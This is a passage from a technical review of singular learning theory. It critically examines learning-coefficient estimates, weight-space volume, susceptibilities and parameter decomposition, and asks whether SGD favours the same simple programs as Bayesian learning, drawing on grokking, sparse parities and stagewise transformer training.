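The straight lines also don't quite match the theory. By the quantisation formula from earlier, the number of *bits* per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, should be proportional to the LLC. If the LLC doubles, a model that needed 16 levels should then need 256, whereas it would need only 32 if the number of levels were itself proportional to the LLC. The paper's introduction describes a linear relationship between the LLC and compressibility in bits, but its results and captions describe one between the LLC and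 the number of levels. A good fit may not distinguish the two, because if the number of levels only doubles over the fitted range, a straight line relates the levels to their logarithm with an $R^2$ of about 0.99.

The formula predicts far too few bits per weight. With a tolerance of 0.5, it gives $\lambda/d$ bits per weight, where $d$ is the number of weights. An LLC of a few hundred in a model with a billion weights would mean less than a millionth of a bit per weight, whereas rounding each weight to one of just three levels takes more than one bit. The formula is only a heuristic for small tolerances, so it shouldn't be expected to be exact, but the experiment can support only a correlation between the LLC and compressibility.

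Training time could account for much of that correlation. For most of the models, the estimated LLC and the number of levels needed both rise smoothly during training. Urdshals and colleagues note that their plots look similar with the training step in place of the LLC. Their results therefore do not show that the LLC predicts compressibility better than the length of training does.

They also tried other ways of damaging or compressing the models.

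| Method | Result as the estimated LLC rises |
|---|---|
| Quantisation with the range set by the largest weight | More levels needed, but worse linear fits |
| Factorisation: dropping the smallest singular values of some weight matrices | A larger share of the weights needed in most cases; levels off late in training for the largest model |
| Noise proportional to each weight | Less noise tolerated in most cases |
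| Noise of equal strength on all weights | No simple pattern |
| Pruning: removing random attention heads, then retraining | Not compared, because the loss curves were too irregular |

The results for factorisation and proportional noise mostly agree with the idea that a higher LLC means less redundancy. Changes in the typical size of the weights during training probably distort the equal-noise results, because the same noise does more damage to small weights.

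### Measuring the volume directly

To estimate the volume around a trained network, Scherlis and Belrose pick a random direction in weight space, move away from the trained weights until the KL divergence from the original predictions reaches a cutoff, and record the distance $r$. For a network with $d$ weights, the volume is proportional to the average of $r^d$ over all directions.

The power $d$ makes this average very hard to estimate. In a network with a million weights, a direction that extends 1% further than another counts about $10^{4321}$ times as much, so a few rare directions contribute nearly all of the volume. A sample of ordinary directions usually gives far too low a volume. To reduce the error, Scherlis and Belrose sample flatter directions more often, using the Adam training method's record of squared slopes to find them. Large overestimates are very unlikely, so when two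 versions of the method disagree, Scherlis and Belrose trust the larger volume.

The volume around Pythia-31M fell steadily during training, as expected if the network needs a longer description as it learns more. In a second experiment, Scherlis and Belrose compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights. One was trained normally, and the other was also trained to do badly on a separate "poison" set of images. The poisoned network ended up with the smaller volume, and so was more complex by this measure, even when they measured both on clean training images on which the two networks behaved indistinguishably. For much of training, though, the poisoned network had the larger volume, because the extra objective slowed its learning.

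The volume estimates disagree with the LLC estimates. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the cutoff for Pythia-31M, the volume shrank with an exponent of about $d/2$ (around 15 million), as in a regular model, whereas LLC estimates are in the hundreds. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the difference comes from their use of KL divergence or from the Gaussian prior, which limits how much flat directions can contribute.

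Their sampling method may also be responsible. Suppose the loss depends on only one of $d = 1{,}000{,}000$ weights and equals $w_1^2$. Almost every random direction changes $w_1$ a little, so the distance to the cutoff $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and its $d$-th power is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$. A limited sample therefore suggests an exponent of 500,000, although the true exponent is $1/2$. Scherlis and Belrose propose a slower check in which the volume would be calculated from a series of SGLD runs at different temperatures.

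### The learning coefficient of a single head

To distinguish a network's parts, the refined LLC measures one component at a time, such as an attention head, while holding all the other weights fixed. If $u$ is a change to the weights of component $c$, and $K_c(u)$ is the resulting excess loss, then the refined LLC is the exponent $\lambda_c$ in the volume law for $K_c$. Ji and colleagues credit this definition to Wang and colleagues, who used it to separate the roles of attention heads in models with known mechanisms.

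Ji and colleagues tested the measure on nested brackets, where a model must predict which closing bracket comes next. Pythia-1B has 144 components, because each of its 16 layers has eight attention heads and one block of neurons. They first altered the components' outputs to identify 26 that carry out the task in five stages. For example, when they removed the information about open brackets from the components that store it, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%.

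They then ranked all 144 components by estimated LLC and by how much the predictions changed when they set each component's output to zero. The rank correlation was 0.64, so components with a higher LLC tended to affect the predictions more. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

During training, changes in a curvature-based estimate of the LLC agreed least with changes in a component's effect inside the bracket mechanism, where agreement would have been most useful. The correlation was 0.09 for the 26 components in the mechanism, compared with a typical 0.47 for components outside it. Ji and colleagues explain that the components in the mechanism became stronger along directions that were already constrained, which does not add new directions to the count, so a component can have a larger effect without becoming more complex.

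In this approach, a part of the effective program is whichever head or block of neurons the researcher picks. The architecture sets these boundaries, but a mechanism may share a head with others or extend over several heads. The LLCs of the parts also need not sum to the LLC of the whole. If the loss is $(u+v)^2$, each weight has an LLC of $1/2$ by itself, and so does the pair, because one weight can compensate for the other. The eight heads in Pythia-1B's first layer are slightly redundant in this way, with a joint LLC estimate 5.8% below the sum of their separate estimates.

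### Susceptibilities

Susceptibilities measure how a component responds to a small change in the data. *Structural Inference* (2025), by Garrett Baker and colleagues, applied them to small language models. Suppose that we replace a small fraction $h$ of the training distribution with another kind of data, such as computer code. Let $\phi$ be a quantity that depends on one component, such as the excess loss when only that component's weights move. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of $\phi$ over the sampled weights changes with $h$:

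$$\chi = \left.\frac{d}{dh}\,\mathbb{E}_h[\phi]\right|_{h=0} = -n\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi,\;L'-L\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss on the original data and $L'$ is the loss on the new kind. The covariance means that nobody has to retrain the network. The same random samples that give an LLC estimate also give the susceptibility.

For example, suppose that half of the inputs are prose and half are code, and that a weight error $w_1$ affects only prose while $w_2$ affects only code. The loss is $\tfrac14w_1^2+\tfrac14w_2^2$. To study the first weight, we take $\phi = \tfrac14w_1^2$. A larger share of prose constrains $w_1$ more tightly, so its average error falls and $\chi = -1/(2n\beta)$. A larger share of code constrains $w_1$ less, so $\chi = +1/(2n\beta)$. The signs show which kind of data the weight affects. The LLC cannot show this because it is $1/2$ for both weights.

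Baker and colleagues measured how each attention head in a language model with about three million weights responded to many kinds of text. The response patterns separated induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, from heads that predict common short phrases. A part of the effective program would then be a group of components that respond to data in similar ways. Such a group fits the idea of a mechanism better than a single head does, but the groups depend on which kinds of data the researcher tries. *Patterning* (2026) uses the LLC to measure the complexity of a solution and susceptibilities to measure the link between data and structure.

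Susceptibilities have the same sampling problems as the LLC. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), which applies them to models of granular materials and percolation, describes choosing settings that keep the sampler stable at every checkpoint, but does not settle how robust that procedure is. If the samples leave the region where the network's behaviour is preserved, as they did in Pythia-1B, the susceptibilities describe the responses of networks that behave differently from the trained one.

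### Dividing the weights into mechanisms

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduces attribution-based parameter decomposition, which looks for vectors $P_1, \dots, P_C$ that add up to the network's weights, without assuming that the network's parts are heads or neurons. Each vector, or component, has an entry for every weight, so it can extend over several layers, and several components can share a neuron. The paper defines the network's mechanisms as the set of components that minimises the total description length of the network's behaviour per data point.

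This favours useful divisions. Suppose that a network has 1,000 components of 100 bits each and uses only three of them on any one input. Naming the three takes about 30 bits and describing them takes 300, so describing the network's behaviour on that input takes about 330 bits. If the network were a single component, the description would take 100,000 bits for every input. Splitting the components too finely would also be wasteful, because each input would then need many of them.

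The method trains the components by gradient descent. It uses the gradients of the outputs to estimate which components matter for each input, and it rewards solutions that use few components and keep them simple. In one test, a toy network represented more input features than it had hidden neurons, so the features had to share neurons. The method recovered the separate mechanisms for individual features, which are not visible in single neurons. The published tests use toy networks like this one, where the researchers knew the right answer in advance.

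Here, a part of the effective program is a direction in weight space that the network uses on some inputs and not on others. This is closer to Furman's idea of a program built from simple pieces than a list of heads is. However, the length that the method minimises is counted per input, so it does not measure the size of the whole program. If one of the two networks that add modulo 113 stores a complete table, each input uses a single row, and naming the row and giving its answer takes only about 20 bits. If the other uses a 5,000-bit trigonometric mechanism, every input needs all 5,000 bits. The table therefore looks far simpler per input, although storing all of it takes about 87,000 bits. This does not make the method's divisions wrong, because it only compares ways of dividing one network. It would presumably find different parts in the two networks, with thousands of separate rows in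 one and a few frequencies in the other.

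## Whether gradient descent favours the same programs as Bayesian learning

The theorem that learning favours a small learning coefficient $\lambda$ applies to a Bayesian posterior, which weighs every setting of the weights at once. Large networks are instead trained with methods like stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from one random setting and repeatedly steps down the slope of the loss on a small batch of examples, so it uses only information from the weights it passes through. Levine notes that Bayesian learning and SGD may be closer than they look, because Khan and Rue derived SGD and many other training methods as approximations of a single Bayesian update rule.

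In the free energy formula, the posterior moves between solutions as the number of examples grows, whereas in training the dataset often stays fixed while the number of steps grows. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* therefore treats which solution the posterior favours and when SGD reaches it as separate questions.

### Volume and vanishing gradients

In comments on *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman gives two reasons why learning might favour degenerate weights. The first is volume, because more of weight space lies close to a degenerate solution, which raises its posterior probability. The second is vanishing gradients. The loss depends on the weights only through the function they compute, so it has no slope along a degenerate direction and very little slope nearby. Gradient descent therefore slows down near degenerate weights and has trouble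 leaving them. Furman thinks both mechanisms push towards degenerate solutions, but either can act without the other.

Suppose the network $f(x) = abcx$ should compute $f(x) = x$, the loss is $\tfrac12(abc-1)^2$, and all three weights start at 0.01. The slope for each weight is roughly the product of the other two, or 0.0001. If we measure time as steps multiplied by step size, the weights take about 98 units to grow from 0.01 to 0.5 and only 1.4 more to reach 0.9. For most of its training, the network computes almost exactly zero, and more data would not shorten the delay. A Bayesian learner with 100 examples would give these starting weights almost no probability, because their excess loss of 0.5 contributes a factor of $e^{-50}$.

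Volume can also matter to a Bayesian learner without affecting gradient descent. In the earlier network $f(x) = w_1w_2^2x$, with zero as the true function, $\lambda$ is $1/2$ at $(0,1)$ and $1/4$ at $(1,0)$. With enough data, the posterior concentrates on the line $w_2=0$. But gradient descent with small steps and no noise, started from $(0.1,\,1)$, moves to about $(0,\,0.99)$ and stops. The loss is at its minimum there, so the gradient is zero and doesn't move the weights towards the more degenerate solutions.

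### Noise in a valley of perfect solutions

Random noise can supply the missing pull. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies weights that follow the slope of the loss while receiving equal noise in every direction. In its example, the loss is proportional to $w_1^2w_2^4$, so the valley around $w_1=0$ is 100 times as wide at $w_2=0.1$ as at $w_2=1$. The noise makes the weights jitter across the valley and drift towards its wide end. By a heuristic calculation in the paper, this drift has strength $2/w_2$ in suitable units, which is enough to carry the weights to the origin. They then stay on the line $w_2=0$, where $\lambda=1/4$, and wander along it.

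For any analytic loss, Larsson derives a candidate for this motion, which always leads from larger to smaller $\lambda$. This is probably the most direct link so far between $\lambda$ and gradient-based training. But Larsson does not prove that the real process converges to the candidate, and the result covers only weights that already have minimal loss.

The noise in SGD also varies with direction. At $(0,1)$, a batch with noisy labels pushes the weights off the line $w_1=0$, but no batch moves the weights at $(1,0)$, where both directions are degenerate.

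The post *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* simulated both situations in landscapes with one or two weights. When a line of perfect solutions had a non-degenerate direction, SGD zigzagged along it towards the most degenerate point, which the posterior would also favour. When both directions were degenerate, SGD stayed wherever it met the line, although no barrier separated it from the more degenerate point. Degeneracy can therefore prevent SGD from finding the solution with the smallest $\lambda$.

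In experiments on small networks, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*) estimated how often SGD ends at each function that fits the training data, and found that this frequency is related to the function's Bayesian posterior probability. But the experiments compared functions, so they cannot show whether SGD and the posterior favour the same *program* for a function.

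*Almost Bayesian* relates SGD to Bayesian learning by modelling late training as diffusion through a porous material. It predicts that SGD's final distribution is a Bayesian posterior adjusted for how easily SGD can reach each region. In a test on a simple two-class problem, the KL divergence between the posterior and the adjusted SGD distribution was only 0.009. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the adjustment's scale by comparing predicted and observed SGD distributions. They also approximated the posterior with SGLD, the noisy gradient method used to estimate the LLC. The prediction depends on SGD settling into a steady state, which it may not do.

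### Simple solutions without noise

Gradient descent can also find simple solutions first without any noise. A deep linear network that starts with small weights learns the target matrix's singular values from largest to smallest. With two layers, the learned strength $w$ of a singular value $s$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 2w(s-w).$$

If $w$ starts at 0.001, a singular value of 4 is half learned at time 1.04 and a singular value of 1 at time 3.45. Between these times, the network computes a low-rank approximation and stays near a saddle point, where the loss is flat but not minimal. In this example, the vanishing gradients bias training towards simple functions early on, although the network eventually learns the full matrix.

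*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) added a realistic model of SGD noise to these equations. The noise slowed learning but did not change its order. The derivation assumes a special relation between the layers' weights, but the pattern also held in experiments without this relation.

Research on other networks is divided. Corlouer and colleagues cite experiments in which convolutional networks and transformers switched from high to low noise during training reached the same solution as those trained with low noise throughout. They also cite a result that noise leads to sparser solutions in diagonal linear networks. Furman tentatively believes that the loss, not the noise, explains which solutions training finds, but acknowledges that this is controversial. If Furman is right, Larsson's mechanism may have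 little to do with why real networks generalise.

### Programs that gradient descent misses

A pseudorandom function combines a secret key with an input to produce an output that looks random to anyone who lacks the key and has only polynomial time. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of cryptography depends on them. Suppose the key has 128 bits and each output is one bit. A Bayesian learner that knows the rule but not the key could rule out about half of the remaining keys with each example, so 150 examples would almost certainly be enough to identify the key. A network's weights can encode both the rule and a key, so a Bayesian learner over weights can also find the function, though it needs more examples to learn the rule.

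SGD runs in polynomial time, so it cannot learn such a function from examples. If it could, it would distinguish the outputs from random ones and break the cryptography. The Bayesian learner can learn it only because we ignore the computation needed to check every setting of the weights.

A sparse parity is a different kind of obstacle. The inputs have $n$ bits, and the label indicates whether an odd number of $k$ particular bits are 1. With $n=100$ and $k=5$, there are about 75 million possible choices of bits, and a Bayesian learner can almost always identify the right one from 40 examples. According to a comment on Furman's post, neural networks can learn sparse parities in close to $n^k$ steps, which here is ten billion.

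The reason is that two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. A guess with four of the five bits right therefore predicts no better than chance, so its loss does not reveal that it is close. The gradient of a suitable network does contain some information about the answer, but the amount shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows. Parities, unlike pseudorandom functions, can be learned efficiently by other methods. Without label noise, each example is a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination can solve about a hundred of them quickly.

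Some complicated targets are much easier because gradient descent can learn them in parts. Suppose each input bit is $+1$ or $-1$, and compare these two targets:

$$x_1x_2x_3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3.$$

To learn the single product, a network has to find all three relevant bits at once, out of 161,700 possible sets of three among 100 bits. To learn the sum, it can first find $x_1$, then the bit that matters together with $x_1$, then the last one. These three steps take at most $100+99+98=297$ comparisons in total. Leap complexity measures how many new variables a learner must find at once in the hardest step.

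Furman cites research on leap complexity as evidence that what SGD learns first can shape what it learns later. Two networks trained on the same data might therefore end up with different effective programs because they learned different parts first. Bayesian learning doesn't depend on history in this way, because Bayes' rule gives the same posterior for the same independent examples in any order.

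### Stages in transformer training

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar step-by-step process in transformers by estimating the LLC throughout training. They trained a two-layer language model with about three million weights, and a model with about 50,000 weights that had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. They divided training into stages at the points where the LLC curve levelled off, then checked what each model learned in each stage.

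| Model | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predicts each token from the one before it |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences and uses position |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Forms heads that attend to the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads |
| Linear rule | 0–1,000 | Learns the best guess that ignores the examples |
| Linear rule | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
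| Linear rule | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Improves on typical inputs, gets worse on unusually large ones |

Each model also had a fifth stage, in which no significant change was found. Other training runs had similar stages. The LLC curve therefore appears to reveal changes in a network's mechanism even when researchers don't know in advance what to look for.

This does not show that SGD prefers simple programs. If the LLC rises while the loss falls, the network may be trading simplicity for accuracy, as the free energy formula predicts a posterior will do with more data. But deep linear networks also learn increasingly complex functions, for reasons unrelated to a posterior. The LLC fell during steps 6,500–8,500 of the language model's training and steps 40,000–320,000 of the other model's, and Hoogland and colleagues say that no current theory fully accounts for this. In the other model,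 many weights in the normalisation layers fell to zero, which may partly explain the fall in its LLC.

They call for further work on whether changes in degeneracy *cause* changes in the mechanism. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) likewise describes the connection between Bayesian theory and stages in SGD training as conjectural. To test for a preference, we would need two solutions with about the same loss and a reason to think training could reach either.

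### Grokking and weight decay

Grokking, the delayed jump in accuracy described earlier for modular addition, comes closer to such a test, because the memorising and trigonometric solutions both fit the training data. The *Basin-Selection* paper trained a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden neurons on addition modulo 53, using 100 random starting points. On average, the estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs increased, while training accuracy hardly changed. We would expect this if SGD moved from a complex solution to a simpler one.

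The paper's formulas do not show that the generalising solution has the smaller $\lambda$. With $p=53$ and $K=1{,}024$ neurons, $\lambda$ is at most $\tfrac12pK = 27{,}136$ for the memorising solution and $\tfrac12K(3p-1) = 80{,}896$ for a typical generalising one. These numbers are not directly comparable, because the memorising formula treats the first layer's weights as fixed. The trained network may also use fewer distinct neurons, which would lower its $\lambda$. The evidence for the paper's account is therefore the measured fall in the LLC. The paper leaves open how SGD is connected to the posterior.

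Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to predict how long grokking takes. The hypothesis borrows from the Arrhenius law of chemistry, which relates the speed of a reaction to the energy needed to start it. If a network memorises the data at step $i$ and generalises at step $j$, the proposed law is

$$j-i \;\propto\; e^{\beta(F_i-F_j)},$$

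where $F_i$ and $F_j$ are the free energies at those steps and $\beta$ depends on settings such as the learning rate.

Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. Among these, the logarithm of the delay fell as the free energy difference rose, but the difference explained little of its variation. Lakkapragada counts the downward slope as support, although the formula as written gives an upward slope when $\beta$ is positive. A second test, on 60 very small networks that learn to represent features, was inconclusive because the direction of the slope depended on how Lakkapragada identified the transitions.

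A more basic problem with the hypothesis is that, in chemistry, the speed of a reaction depends on the height of the barrier between the start and the end, not on the energy difference between them. If two transitions lower the free energy by the same amount but have barriers that differ by 10 units, the one with the higher barrier takes about 22,000 times as long at $\beta=1$. Lakkapragada did not measure barriers and lists this as future work. The study also leaves out the networks that never grokked, so it cannot show how often SGD reaches the generalising solution.

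Weight decay could explain grokking without singular learning theory. It penalises large weights, so if two solutions fit the training data equally well, it favours the one with smaller weights. Furman writes that weight decay must drive the change in the modular addition experiment, and that researchers understand fairly well how it does so. The *Basin-Selection* experiment also used weight decay, so a fall in the LLC does not show that SGD itself favours degenerate solutions. The penalty may have simplified the network and so lowered its LLC. Furman doubts that this explanation necessarily extends far beyond grokking. It also does not explain the order in which deep linear networks learn when they are trained without weight decay.

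### Paths between programs

Furman proposes that a full account of learning needs to describe the paths between programs as well as the programs themselves. Because many training methods work reasonably well, Furman looks for the explanation in the loss, which they share. The loss combines the parameter-function map with a measure of how far the resulting function is from the target. The measure is simple. If a network's function could move in a straight line towards the target, its squared error would fall throughout, reaching a quarter of its initial value at the halfway point. The difficult part is the parameter-function map, which determines which functions the network can reach next through small changes to its weights.

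Furman conjectures that programs with shared parts are close together in weight space, and that simpler programs lie on the way to more complex ones. Gradient descent could then build a program step by step, without searching through all possible programs as Solomonoff induction does. This would explain why training is efficient, why it favours simple programs, and why learning often happens in stages. Furman calls the idea speculative and imprecise, and has not defined what it means for two programs to be adjacent.

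Deep linear networks fit the conjecture because each low-rank approximation leads to the next. The target $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ fits it too. A sparse parity shows that a short program is not enough, because a few lines of code can compute it but there is no sequence of partial solutions with steadily falling loss. The learning coefficient describes only the neighbourhood of one solution, so we cannot use it to determine whether such a sequence leads to that solution from the network's starting weights.
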